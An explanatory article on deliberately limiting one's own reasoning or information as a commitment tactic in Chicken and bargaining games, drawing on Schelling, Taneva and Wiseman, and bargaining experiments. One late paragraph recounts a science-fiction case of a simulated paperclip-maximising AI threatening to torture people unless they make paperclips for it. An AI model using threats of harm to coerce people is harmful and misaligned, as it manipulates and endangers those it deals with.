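# Deliberately limiting one's own reasoning as a commitment in Chicken and bargaining

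## Chicken, bargaining and the power to bind oneself

A player in a conflict might deliberately limit her own reasoning as a tactic. She chooses not to work something out, such as what her opponent will do or what her own best reply would be, and lets the opponent see that she hasn't. The tactic belongs to game theory, the study of situations in which each participant's best action depends on what the others do. It derives from Thomas Schelling's point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a player can gain by giving up some of her own options, because losing them changes what her opponent will do. Economists use the term "commitment" for a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options.

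### The game of Chicken

Chicken takes its name from a dare between drivers. Bertrand Russell described the game in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. Two people drive very fast cars towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. Whoever swerves first loses. Russell raised the example because he thought the governments of East and West were playing the same game with nuclear weapons.

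Call the drivers Ann and Bob, and put numbers (payoffs) on the outcomes. If both swerve, each gets 0. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight they crash, and each loses 10. Ann's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

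A player's best response is the action that gives her the most, given what the other player does. If Bob swerves, Ann's best response is to go straight, since she gets 1 instead of 0. If Bob goes straight, her best response is to swerve, since she loses 1 instead of 10. The same holds for Bob.

Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each player maximises her own expected payoff, given the others' predicted strategies. Players could not all believe any other prediction, because at least one of them would prefer to depart from it. Chicken has two "pure" equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either Ann goes straight and Bob swerves, or Bob goes straight and Ann swerves.

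There is also a "mixed" equilibrium, in which both drivers leave the choice partly to chance. Suppose Bob goes straight with probability p. If Ann swerves, she gets 0 when Bob swerves too and −1 when he doesn't, which averages −p. If she goes straight, she gets +1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, which averages 1 − 11p. Ann will randomise only if the two are equally good:

−p = 1 − 11p, so p = 0.1.

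The game is symmetric, so Ann also goes straight one time in ten. Each driver then expects −0.1, and they crash in one meeting in a hundred. Both would be better off if both always swerved, but that isn't an equilibrium, because a driver who was sure the other would swerve would go straight.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the economics prize the two men shared that year, models a territorial dispute between two countries as the same game. It concludes that, for plausible numbers, a better outcome for the loser makes war less likely. The same is true here. If a lone swerver lost nothing, the equilibrium probability of going straight would fall from 1/10 to 1/11.

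Nothing in the payoff matrix favours one pure equilibrium over the other. Myerson, following Schelling, holds that anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it and so to play it. His example is a similar game in which two people each either claim a valuable asset or defer. A shared understanding that one of them owns the asset settles who claims it. Two strangers on a road may have no such understanding, in which case a driver who wants to win has to create an asymmetry herself.

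### Throwing out the steering wheel

Suppose Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window while Bob watches. She can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the matrix. Bob now chooses between −1 and −10, so he swerves, and Ann gets +1 instead of the −0.1 she would expect in the mixed equilibrium. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes this as turning a one-stage game into a two-stage one, with the commitment first and the original game second.

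It is a strange result if one comes to it from ordinary decision-making. Someone choosing alone, and not worried about temptation, never gains by losing an option, because she could simply have left it unused. Ann gains only because Bob's choice depends on what he expects her to do. That is also why the trick is fragile. It needs three things:

- Bob has to see it. Otherwise he plays as before, and if he goes straight one time in ten, Ann's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. That is no better than she had with the wheel, and the chance of a crash has gone from 1% to 10%. Nor is it enough to tell him, since a driver who still had her wheel could tell him the same thing. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks it, and plans to announce the machine a few days later. The attack comes first.
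- Ann has to be unable to undo it. If she has a spare wheel under the seat, Bob can work out that she would sooner refit it and lose 1 than crash and lose 10. So he goes straight.
- It has to come before Bob's choice. If he has already thrown out his own wheel, all Ann does by throwing out hers is guarantee the crash.

The second condition is close to what game theorists call credibility, which means that the other side has good reason to believe the player will carry out a commitment or threat. Collins describes a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. Once the service has been bad, complaining gives her −1 and keeping quiet gives her 1, so she will keep quiet. The company can foresee this. It earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good, so it provides bad service whether or not she makes the threat. Ann is in the customer's position when she shouts "I'm going straight whatever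 you do" with both hands on the wheel. The economist Reinhard Selten later turned this kind of reasoning into a formal test called subgame perfection. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game they might reach, including the parts where someone would have to carry out a threat.

A commitment doesn't have to be total, though. Suppose Ann damages her steering so that she will go straight with probability q and otherwise swerve. By the same arithmetic as before, Bob prefers to swerve as soon as q exceeds 0.1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling with seeing the use of such threats, which leave some things to chance, against an opponent whom nothing may deter. Say there is a probability e that Bob is a driver who goes straight no matter what. With q above 0.1 the ordinary Bob swerves, and Ann's expected payoff is

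(1 − e)q − e(1 + 9q) = q(1 − 10e) − e.

If e is below 0.1, Ann's expected payoff rises with q, so she should lock her steering completely. If e is above 0.1, her payoff falls with q, and she does better with the weakest lock that still makes the ordinary Bob swerve.

### Dividing a pie

Most bargaining offers more outcomes than Chicken's four. The simplest model of it is the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash. Two players each claim a share of a pie at the same time. Each gets what she claimed if the claims add up to no more than the whole pie, and otherwise both get nothing.

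With a pie of 10, every pair of positive claims that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. The players could claim 5 each, or Ann could claim 9 and Bob 1. In the second case, Bob would get nothing if he raised his claim and less than 1 if he lowered it. The difficulty from Chicken is therefore worse here, because there are more equilibria. If the players may claim only 6 or 4, the demand game is almost the same as Chicken. Both get nothing if both claim 6, and each wants to claim 6 while the other settles for 4. The difference is that a player who claims 4 gets 4 whatever the other does, whereas a driver who swerves would prefer that the other swerve too.

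In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes a division and Bob accepts or refuses it. If he refuses, both get nothing. If Bob cares only about his own share, he will accept anything above zero, so Ann, foreseeing that, offers him the smallest amount she can. Bob might threaten to refuse any offer under 8, but once Ann has offered him 1, refusing gains him nothing. If, before she made her proposal, he could visibly bind himself to refuse anything under 8, she would have to offer 8 and keep 2.

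### Schelling on binding oneself

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he thought of the idea of commitment as a graduate student, while reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw commitment in practice, before he wrote about it.

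Schelling's 1956 essay starts from the indeterminacy just described. Buyer and seller both prefer any price within some range to no sale. Each will concede only if she thinks the other won't, and what the other will do depends on what he expects of her. Schelling thought the players' tactics may fix an outcome when the logic of the situation doesn't, and he singled out tactics in which a player voluntarily and irreversibly gives up freedom of choice. They rest, he wrote, on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

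His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, she has no reason to believe him when he says he won't go higher. To make his claim true, he places an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would do better to walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can only take $16,000 or keep the house, and if she sells, the buyer forfeits nothing.

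In this example, the forfeit has to be at least $4,000 to keep the price at $16,000. With only $1,000 at stake, the buyer would still come out ahead at $18,500, and a seller who knew this could hold out for that price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a similar general rule, that a commitment will not bring large concessions if the penalty for reversing it is small.

Schelling recognized a weakness in his own device. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party ought to accept. According to Schelling, such a contract shifts the negotiation to someone the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less willing to concede. Betting with many people would help, since the seller would then have to buy them all out.

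Schelling thought that people use cruder versions of this kind of commitment all the time. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may work up their members so much that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2. Management then faces a strike that the union has made itself unable to call off. Schelling cautioned that an observer can seldom tell whether the leaders planned this, and that neither side knows quite how strong the commitment is.

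To isolate the logic of commitment, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to attach them to an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. In the two pie games, a commitment turns the demand game into an ultimatum game with the committed player as proposer. If both players commit at once to incompatible claims, there is no deal. The essay also contains a version of Chicken without the discarded wheel, in which one driver speeds up so that he cannot stop and the other has to yield if he realises this. Schelling borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law to describe how the committed player leaves the other with the last chance to avoid disaster.

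Schelling (1960) reprinted the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* as part of a wider theory that most conflicts, from strikes to nuclear deterrence, are essentially bargaining situations. The book greatly influenced the field. Myerson quotes John Harsanyi and Selten, who shared a Nobel prize with Nash, crediting Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

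Schelling also denied in the essay that greater intelligence or skill in debate is always an advantage in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. The threat of mutual destruction does not deter someone who cannot understand it, and the other side's commitment cannot deter someone who is known to be unable to receive messages.

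Those are mostly cases of people who can't think something through or hear about it. Suppose instead that Ann can, that she still has her steering wheel, and that no bet penalises her for swerving. She will go straight unless she works out that Bob is going straight too, and she hasn't worked it out. Bob gains by going straight only if she reaches that conclusion and swerves. If he can see that she won't, he seems to face the same choice between −1 and −10 as when she had thrown away her wheel. But not thinking may not commit her as well as throwing away the wheel did. Bob could see that the wheel was out of her reach, while it is much less clear how he could observe that she isn't thinking, or what would stop her from starting a second before the crash.

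## How refusing information can pay

Bob can tell more easily whether Ann is looking at the road than whether she is thinking, so this section starts with facts that a player could observe, such as which way the other driver is steering, what a report contains, or what a threat demands. A player practises strategic ignorance when she declines information she could have because others would act differently if they knew she had it. People also refuse information for reasons that would apply even without an opponent, such as putting off bad news.

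### Information for someone choosing alone

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone choosing alone. Expected utility is the average of her possible payoffs, weighted by how probable she thinks each is.

The proof is short. Let s be the fact she doesn't know, a an action, and u(a, s) what she gets from that action if s is the fact. If she acts without looking, she has to pick one action for all cases, and the best she can do is

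max over a of Σ P(s) u(a, s).

If she looks first, she sees some signal x and can then pick a different action for each x, which gives her

Σ P(x) [max over a of Σ P(s | x) u(a, s)].

After looking, she can disregard x and take the action she would have taken without looking. That gives her the first amount, so the second can't be smaller. The second is larger whenever some signal she might see would make another action strictly better than the one she had planned.

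Suppose the car coming towards Ann has no driver, and will veer off the road with probability 0.9 and keep straight with probability 0.1. The payoffs are those of the Chicken matrix. If Ann can't see what the car is doing, going straight and swerving both give her an expected payoff of −0.1. If she can see it, she goes straight when it veers off and swerves when it doesn't, which raises her expected payoff by 0.9, to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

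Good's result assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort, and that Ann will draw the right conclusion from what she sees and act on it. It also assumes that the probabilities P(s) are the same whether or not she looks. This is true of a runaway car, but Bob may be more likely to keep straight if Ann is watching him.

### Being known to know

Now suppose Bob is driving again, and a hidden camera shows Ann his choice just before she makes her own. Bob thinks he is playing ordinary Chicken, and goes straight one time in ten. Ann is in the same position as with the runaway car, and her expected payoff is 0.8.

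Now Bob finds out about the camera. If he swerves, Ann will see it and go straight, and he will lose 1. If he goes straight, she will see that too and swerve, and he will gain 1. So he goes straight every time, and Ann loses 1.

| | How often Bob goes straight | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann can't see Bob's choice | 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ann sees it, and Bob doesn't know | 10% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
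| Ann sees it, and Bob knows | 100% | −1 | +1 |

The camera works equally well in the last two rows, and even in the last one Ann does better by using the picture than by ignoring it. If she kept randomising as before while Bob always went straight, her expected payoff would be −0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −1.9. She is hurt because Bob now goes straight 100% of the time instead of 10%, and he does so because he knows what she will know.

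If Bob couldn't find out whether Ann had a camera, she would have no reason to do without one. Abraham Neyman argued in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991) that extra information doesn't hurt a player if the others don't know she has it. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, make a similar point about players who choose whether to look at a signal. If nobody else can observe the choice, looking is "weakly dominant", meaning it is never worse than not looking, whatever the others do.

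Bob knows about the camera, so Ann might smash it in front of him. This takes away his advantage of moving first but doesn't give it to her, so the two drivers are back in ordinary Chicken, which favours neither of them. Smashing the camera therefore helps Ann less than throwing out the steering wheel, which earned her +1.

Ann may not need to convince Bob completely that she can't see him. Suppose he thinks there is a probability r that she can, and expects her to go straight if she can't. If he goes straight, he gains 1 when she sees him and loses 10 when she doesn't, which averages 11r − 10. If he swerves, he loses 1 either way. He goes straight only if r is above 9/11, or about 82%, so a one-in-five chance that she can't see him is enough to make him swerve. But this depends on his expecting her to go straight when she can't see him, and her not seeing him doesn't by itself give him a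 reason to expect that.

Schelling remarked that genuine ignorance gives no such advantage in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chicken is different because Ann and Bob both want to avoid the crash. Bob can exploit what Ann sees only because he can rely on her to prefer losing 1 to losing 10.

### Threats that don't arrive

A threat is also information that its target might prefer not to have. A kidnapper who wants a ransom would rather not carry out his threat, and makes it because he expects the family to pay. If he can't reach anyone who would pay, he gains nothing from the kidnapping. Schelling suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, that would immediately confine all the victim's interested friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to talk to.

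*The Strategy of Conflict* has many smaller examples. A parent who says "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" gets nowhere if the child is crying too loudly to hear, and Schelling thought children sometimes know this. A business that hands its bad debts to a collection agency no longer has to listen to its debtors' pleas or threats. A couple are arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up. (She has also committed herself to going there, so this case combines a refusal to listen with a commitment of the ordinary kind.)

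These tactics fail if the other side doesn't know about them. Someone who wrongly believes that his threat has got through may commit himself to it and then carry it out when the target doesn't comply, which leaves both worse off. Schelling applied this to the 1943 Detroit race riot, which state troops put down after the local police had been unable to control it. He thought outsiders were harder for a mob to intimidate, partly because they didn't have to live among the rioters afterwards and partly because they were worse at picking up tacit threats. But they also had to show the mob that they weren't picking up the threats, so he wrote that they should catch nobody's eye and not blush at the jeers.

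Being out of town helps the target only if the threatener learns of it before he commits himself. After that, the target's absence just leads him to carry out the threat. Ann had the same problem when she threw out her steering wheel after Bob had thrown out his.

In some of Schelling's cases, the target has a fairly good idea of what the message is. A motorist at a busy junction avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic and takes a right of way that isn't his. He may well guess that the policeman wants him to stop, but he gains because the policeman can't hold him responsible for ignoring a signal he didn't visibly see. If he had visibly seen it and ignored it, the policeman would have had to stop him and write a ticket to protect the authority of the police. Instead, the policeman can treat him as merely stupid and get on with his work. Children avoid a parent's warning glance for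 the same reason, and adults don't ask for permission they expect to be refused.

Schelling's witness in police custody is a harder case. Criminals can't intimidate him into giving false testimony if they can't tell him what to say. Schelling added that this holds even though the witness might infer that they would punish him for saying the wrong thing. He is safe because he can work out only that part of the message, not what they want him to say. If only one lie could help the criminals, and they knew he could work out what it was, keeping him away from them would presumably do less good.

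Refusing information is also much easier than getting rid of it. Schelling observed that "no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something", and described arrangements that people use instead, which have to be in place before the information arrives. Two negotiators can give their offers to a mediator, who tells them only whether the offers are compatible. A government that wants honest income figures has to guarantee that its statisticians will keep them from the tax office.

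### Proving that one hasn't looked

So far Ann has been ignorant of what her opponent does or demands, but a player can also gain by staying ignorant of some fact about the world. In Taneva and Wiseman's example, a government agency needs an internet supplier but lacks the expertise to tell which of two technical solutions would suit it. The agency can publish a detailed report on its operations, from which bidders could work out which solution is suitable.

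There are two bidders. The small company can invest in one of the solutions before the auction, which lets it bid low, or it can invest in neither and bid high. The large company has many other clients and won't invest for this one, so it only chooses between a high and a low bid. In each cell below, the small company's payoff comes first:

| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
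| **Small company invests in the right solution** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Small company doesn't invest** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Small company invests in the wrong solution** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the small company reads the report, it does best to invest in the right solution whatever the large company bids, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the bid is high and 1 instead of 0 if the bid is low. The large company foresees this and bids low, so each gets 1.

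If the small company doesn't read the report, investing means guessing between two equally likely solutions. Against a high bid, guessing yields (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it gets by not investing. Against a low bid, guessing yields (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 on average, less than the 0 it gets by not investing. So the small company doesn't invest, the large company can safely bid high, and each gets 2. The large company gains as much from the small company's ignorance as the small company does. The agency gets neither the low bids nor the right technology it wanted.

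The table also shows that once the large company has settled on a high bid, the small company could get 3 instead of 2 by reading the report after all. The large company knows this, so an assurance that the report is still in its envelope won't satisfy it. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small company could prepare and submit its bid before the report comes out, or immediately afterwards. Their general model assumes that everyone can see whether a player has looked, and that a player who has decided not to look can't change her mind. The commitment in Chicken depended on similar conditions, since Bob could see the discarded wheel and there was no spare.

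Some real decisions come close to meeting these conditions. Before the US Forest Service auctions timber, it can offer bidders its own estimates and let them inspect parts of the forest, but a bidder may choose not to inspect it. If the people invited to an online meeting can see who joined, they can tell who missed what was said there.

Taneva and Wiseman also list earlier work on what economists call the hold-up problem. For example, a supplier may have to buy special machinery to serve one manufacturer. If the manufacturer can find out how much the machinery saves, it can push the price down until the supplier keeps none of the saving. The supplier foresees this and doesn't buy the machinery. A manufacturer that publicly commits to not finding out may therefore get a better-equipped supplier.

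Taneva and Wiseman mainly ask what someone who controls information, such as the agency, can achieve when players are free to refuse it. They call this person the designer. The designer announces what kind of signals she will send. The players then decide, simultaneously and publicly, whether to look at their own signals before choosing their actions. The designer must therefore also ensure that each player expects to do at least as well by looking as by publicly refusing, given that the others will respond to a refusal with equilibrium play. Their central theorem describes exactly which outcomes the designer can still bring about.

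They apply this to two standard models, one of speculators deciding whether to attack a currency and the other of firms deciding whether to invest. In both, if the designer sends the signals that would be best for her if everyone had to look, there is no equilibrium in which everyone looks. In the investment model, the players would accept full information if the only alternative were none, but they refuse the designer's particular selection of it. So the subject of the information isn't enough to tell whether a player will want to stay ignorant.

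Taneva and Wiseman prove that the freedom to refuse information can leave every player worse off, even when the designer is trying to maximize their payoffs. Each player may be tempted to refuse information to influence the others. To prevent this, the designer has to change what she tells them, and the changed information can lead them all to make worse decisions.

### Whether people do it

Refusing free information is strange, so people might not think of it. Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether they do in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, an experiment with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen, later published as *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010). Pairs of participants divided 100 points, worth about $3.60, in a version of the Nash demand game. The proposer made a demand first, then the responder, and both got nothing if their demands were incompatible. Each person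 played 15 rounds in the same role, with a new randomly chosen partner each time.

In one version, the responder decided in advance whether to see the proposer's demand, and the proposer learned of this decision before making the demand. If both players care only about money, a responder who will see the demand is as weak as a responder in the ultimatum game, and the proposer can ask for 99. If the responder won't see it, the two players in effect make their demands simultaneously. This allows many equilibria, but Poulsen and Roos expected people to settle on 50 each because it is the obvious choice.

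Fewer than 40% of responders refused to look in the first round, but the share rose steadily to above 85% by the end. In another version, the proposer couldn't see whether the responder had decided to look, and an average of only 18% refused. The participants had learned to tell when ignorance helps.

The average results were as follows, in points:

| | Proposer's demand | Proposer earned | Responder earned |
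|---|---|---|---|
| Responder doesn't look, and proposer knows | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Responder looks, and proposer knows | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Responder doesn't look, and proposer can't tell | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Responder looks, and proposer can't tell | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

When the proposer knew, responders who didn't look earned about 15 points more than those who did. When the proposer couldn't tell, they earned about 12 points less. The third row is the counterpart of throwing out the steering wheel where nobody can see. The proposer still asks for about 60, the responder asks for about 49, and very often they both get nothing. (These are comparisons between people who chose differently, and more of the looking took place in early rounds, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.)

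Surprisingly, proposers gained nothing when the responder looked at their demand. They asked for more, but well short of 99, and responders often punished high demands by making a demand of their own that ruined the deal for both. In a version where responders always saw the proposer's demand, 22% did this when the proposer asked for 65, and 70% when the proposer asked for 80.

Poulsen and Roos found that a responder was more likely to refuse information if refusing had paid well for her in earlier rounds. So people learned to refuse at least partly by trial and error, although the researchers also saw signs that people came to understand the game better as they played.

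This experiment has fairly clear limits as evidence about deliberately not thinking. The responders avoided seeing a number on a screen, and a computer kept it hidden from them. They could still think about what the proposer would demand, and the tactic relied on their doing so, since the two players reached 50–50 by each expecting the other to see it as the obvious division. A responder who had worked out that the proposer would demand 60 would have had as good a reason to settle for 40 as one who had seen the number.

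### Ignorance as an excuse

People may also be more lenient toward someone who didn't know what effect her choice would have. Conrads and Irlenbusch studied this with 592 participants in Cologne in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (2011), later published as *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (2013). A proposer chose between two options, and a responder accepted or refused the chosen one. If the responder refused, both got nothing. The first option always paid the proposer more, but the responder's payoff depended on chance. Half the time, the first option was better for the responder too. The other half, it gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while the second option gave them nearly equal amounts.

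The responder always knew which case they were in. Conrads and Irlenbusch varied whether the proposer knew, and whether she had any say in it. The table gives the share of responders who were willing to accept the unequal offer:

| | From a proposer who knew | From a proposer who didn't | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer had no choice about knowing | 11 of 16 (69%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 0.077 (one-sided) |
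| The proposer chose whether to look | 14 of 35 (40%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0.326 |
| The proposer chose, but half of all attempts to look failed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 31 (68%) | 0.082 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if ignorance had no effect. The ignorant proposers did better in every row, but the groups are small, and none of the differences is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The middle row bears most directly on strategic ignorance, because there the responder could see that the proposer had chosen not to know, but its result is also the weakest. Conrads and Irlenbusch got a clearer result when they asked the 35 responders in that row who had faced an informed proposer what they would have done if she had stayed ignorant. 21 said they would have accepted, compared with the 14 who actually did (p = 0.016). But the question was hypothetical,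 and people may not behave as they predict.

About a quarter of proposers chose not to look when the responder would find out, compared with about an eighth when the responder wouldn't. This suggests that some proposers used ignorance as an excuse to the responder, not only to avoid feeling guilty. *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment? (2013)* reports a related experiment, in which a third person could punish someone who had divided money unfairly. The third person punished an unfair result less when the divider had deliberately avoided learning how the choice would affect the other party than when the divider had found out first.

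Conrads and Irlenbusch present their results as confirming Schelling's conjecture that ignorance can be a strength. They seem right about the general conjecture, but ignorance helps their proposer for a different reason than it helps Ann in Chicken. Ann benefits from not seeing Bob because she then can't adjust to what he does. The proposer in Cologne moves first, so she can't adjust whether or not she knows the facts. Her ignorance helps because the responder is less inclined to blame her. If he cared only about money, he would accept €1 from anyone, and her ignorance would gain her nothing.

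Ignorance can also be a handicap. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite work by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982), in which bargainers made lower offers to opponents who they knew were unaware of how much money there was to divide. But in a 1960 experiment by Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, where the buyer knew what every deal was worth to both parties and the seller knew only his own payoffs, the sellers tended to do better, though not significantly. Siegel and Fouraker thought the sellers aimed higher and held out longer because they had no realistic idea of what to expect.

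### Helping without counting the cost

The experiments that come closest to studying the avoidance of thought are about helping people. Suppose Carol is deciding which of two friends to rely on. One asks how much trouble a favour will be before agreeing to it, and the other agrees without asking. Carol may reasonably conclude that the first will let her down when the trouble is great, and so prefer the second. The second friend will sometimes do a favour that wasn't worth doing, but she may gain more from Carol's trust than she loses on those favours.

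Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested this in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out what helping would cost before they agreed to help. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers trusted these helpers more, and the helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

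*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five further experiments. The effect replicated for people who help but didn't extend to people who punish. The researchers had also expected observers to think badly of someone who punishes without considering the harm to the target, reasoning that people should think before hurting somebody.

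In the first experiment by Jordan and her colleagues, participants could decline to see the cost, so it is again about refusing data. The second comes closer to refusing to think, because it concerned how long a person considered the cost. But speed is an imperfect sign of how much someone has thought. A person who answers at once may have skipped the calculation, or she may have done it the day before and decided that helping is generally worthwhile. The difference needn't matter to Carol as long as the help arrives, but it would matter to Bob, because if Ann hasn't yet done the calculation, she can still do it and swerve.

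## From facts one observes to facts one can work out

Ann may already know every fact used in the calculation that would make her swerve without knowing the answer. She doesn't need a camera or report to work it out.

### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

Few people know offhand the last digit of 7 to the power 1,234 (1,234 sevens multiplied together), and someone who had to bet on it might think several digits equally likely. But the last digits of successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 1,234 is two more than a multiple of four, the digit is 9. Anyone who knows the multiplication table could have worked this out without observing anything new.

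A logical fact is one that reasoning alone settles. One example is the digit of pi a billion billion billion places after the decimal point. Well-known formulas determine every digit of pi, but nobody has computed that one, so for now a sensible probability that it is a 3 is 1 in 10. The output of a long computer program is also a logical fact, if the program takes no input from outside. Someone with a printout of the program could in principle work out the output by hand, though often the only practical way to learn it is to run the program.

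Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts like these. It fits badly with ordinary probability theory, in which a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic should therefore be certain of every theorem, and should give the correct value of any digit of pi a probability of 1, but nobody can do that. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), an essay about agents who hurry to commit themselves before others do, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that players in a conflict therefore have to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other programs will output, before committing themselves.

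Suppose a program drives Bob's car and Ann has a copy of it. If Bob knows she'll run it, she is as badly off as she was with the hidden camera, because he can install a program that always goes straight. She could smash the camera in front of him, but he can't see whether she has traced through a program in her head, or stop her from doing it later.

Throwing out the steering wheel worked because Bob saw Ann do it, she couldn't undo it, and she did it before he chose. How well refusing to think meets these conditions depends on what Ann refuses to think about. She might decline to work out what Bob will do, how much he is willing to lose, what she should do in response, or how games like this work in general.

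### The opponent's move

If Ann doesn't work out what Bob will do, she has to act on her prior belief, meaning the probability she gave to his going straight before any such calculation. With the payoffs used so far, she does better to go straight if that probability is below 10% and to swerve if it is above. So declining to predict Bob commits her to whichever action is better given her prior belief, which may be swerving.

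Bob can then no longer win by installing a program that always goes straight, because Ann won't find out about it. His best move depends on what she already believes he'll do. If she is confident that he'll give way, she will go straight, so he should give way. If she is nervous that he won't, she will swerve, so he should go straight. Either way, her belief turns out to be correct. Ann's tactic therefore helps her only if she is confident, and in this game she will swerve if she thinks there is even a 10% chance that Bob will go straight.

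Whether she can undo it depends partly on time. If Bob's program takes an hour to run and the cars are ten seconds apart, she can no more get the answer than she could recover a discarded steering wheel. If it takes one second, Bob will expect her to run it before the crash. Even if it takes an hour, she may not stay ignorant enough. She might remember that the last six cars like Bob's all went straight, which would be more than enough to raise her estimate of the chance that he goes straight above 10%.

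### The opponent's resolve

Resolve is how much loss a player will bear before giving way. Suppose Bob can pay 1 to have his car reinforced, which cuts his loss in a crash from 10 to 0.5. He would then always go straight, since he'd get 1 instead of 0 if Ann swerved and −0.5 instead of −1 if she didn't. The extra weight makes the car sit lower on its springs. Ann can see that the car is lower, but she has to work out what that means.

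Suppose also that she goes straight unless she realises that he has reinforced the car. The payoffs, with Ann's first and the cost of the work taken off Bob's, are then:

| | Bob leaves his car alone and swerves | Bob reinforces his car and goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann works out what the springs mean** | +1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Ann doesn't** | +1, −1 | −10, −1.5 |

If Bob expects her to work it out, he pays for the reinforcement, because 0 is better than −1. If he expects her not to, he doesn't pay for it, because −1 is better than −1.5. So Ann gains by not thinking about the springs, as long as Bob knows before he goes to the garage that she won't think about them. If he has already reinforced the car, or had a heavy one to begin with, not thinking about the springs makes her lose 10 instead of 1.

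*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) contains a science-fiction case of the same kind ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). The people of a peaceful future simulate a hostile AI that cares only about making paperclips. The AI threatens to simulate them in turn one day, and to torture them if they haven't made paperclips for it. They study its code to see whether it would carry out the threat. Finding that it would gives them a reason to obey, and they start making paperclips. According to the post, they should have bound themselves to ignore threats before they ran the simulation.

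### One's own best response

Ann may know that Bob is going straight and still not have worked out how to respond. She then follows her default. If that is to go straight, Bob faces a driver who will go straight whatever she learns about him, just as he did when she threw out the wheel, and her prior belief about him no longer matters. Her best response would therefore be the most useful thing for her not to compute, but in Chicken it is also the hardest to avoid computing, since she only has to notice that losing 1 is better than losing 10.

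It is easier to believe that someone hasn't worked out her best response if the choice is complicated. Say Bob offers Ann a 200-page contract worth 1 to her out of a possible 10. If she refuses every contract she can't value in an afternoon, Bob has to offer her something she can quickly recognise as good. But she will also turn down some good contracts that take longer to value.

Even a player who sincerely hasn't done the calculation may do it later. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a thought experiment from decision theory, a man stranded in the desert meets a driver who will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. Abram Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, uses a version in which the driver is an expert at reading faces. A commenter on the essay observed that "There will be time to think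 during the car ride", so the hitchhiker has to show both that he intends to pay and that he won't talk himself out of it on the way.

### The theory of the game

Ann might choose not to think about the subject at all, and so never work out that losing options can help, or that a player who expects a high demand does best to give in to it. Schelling's person who can't understand the threat of mutual destruction is in the same position, but not by choice. Such a player acts from habit. If she has always divided things equally and never thought of doing otherwise, Bob can't argue her down to a share of 1, but if she has always taken what people offered her, he can give her almost nothing.

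This kind of ignorance is fairly hard to undo at the last moment, since a driver about to crash has no time to learn game theory. Other people may even be able to detect it from how a person talks about the conflict. But Ann can't adopt it as a tactic, because her reason for staying ignorant of the theory would be part of the theory. If she has already learned that part, she can't commit herself to forgetting it.

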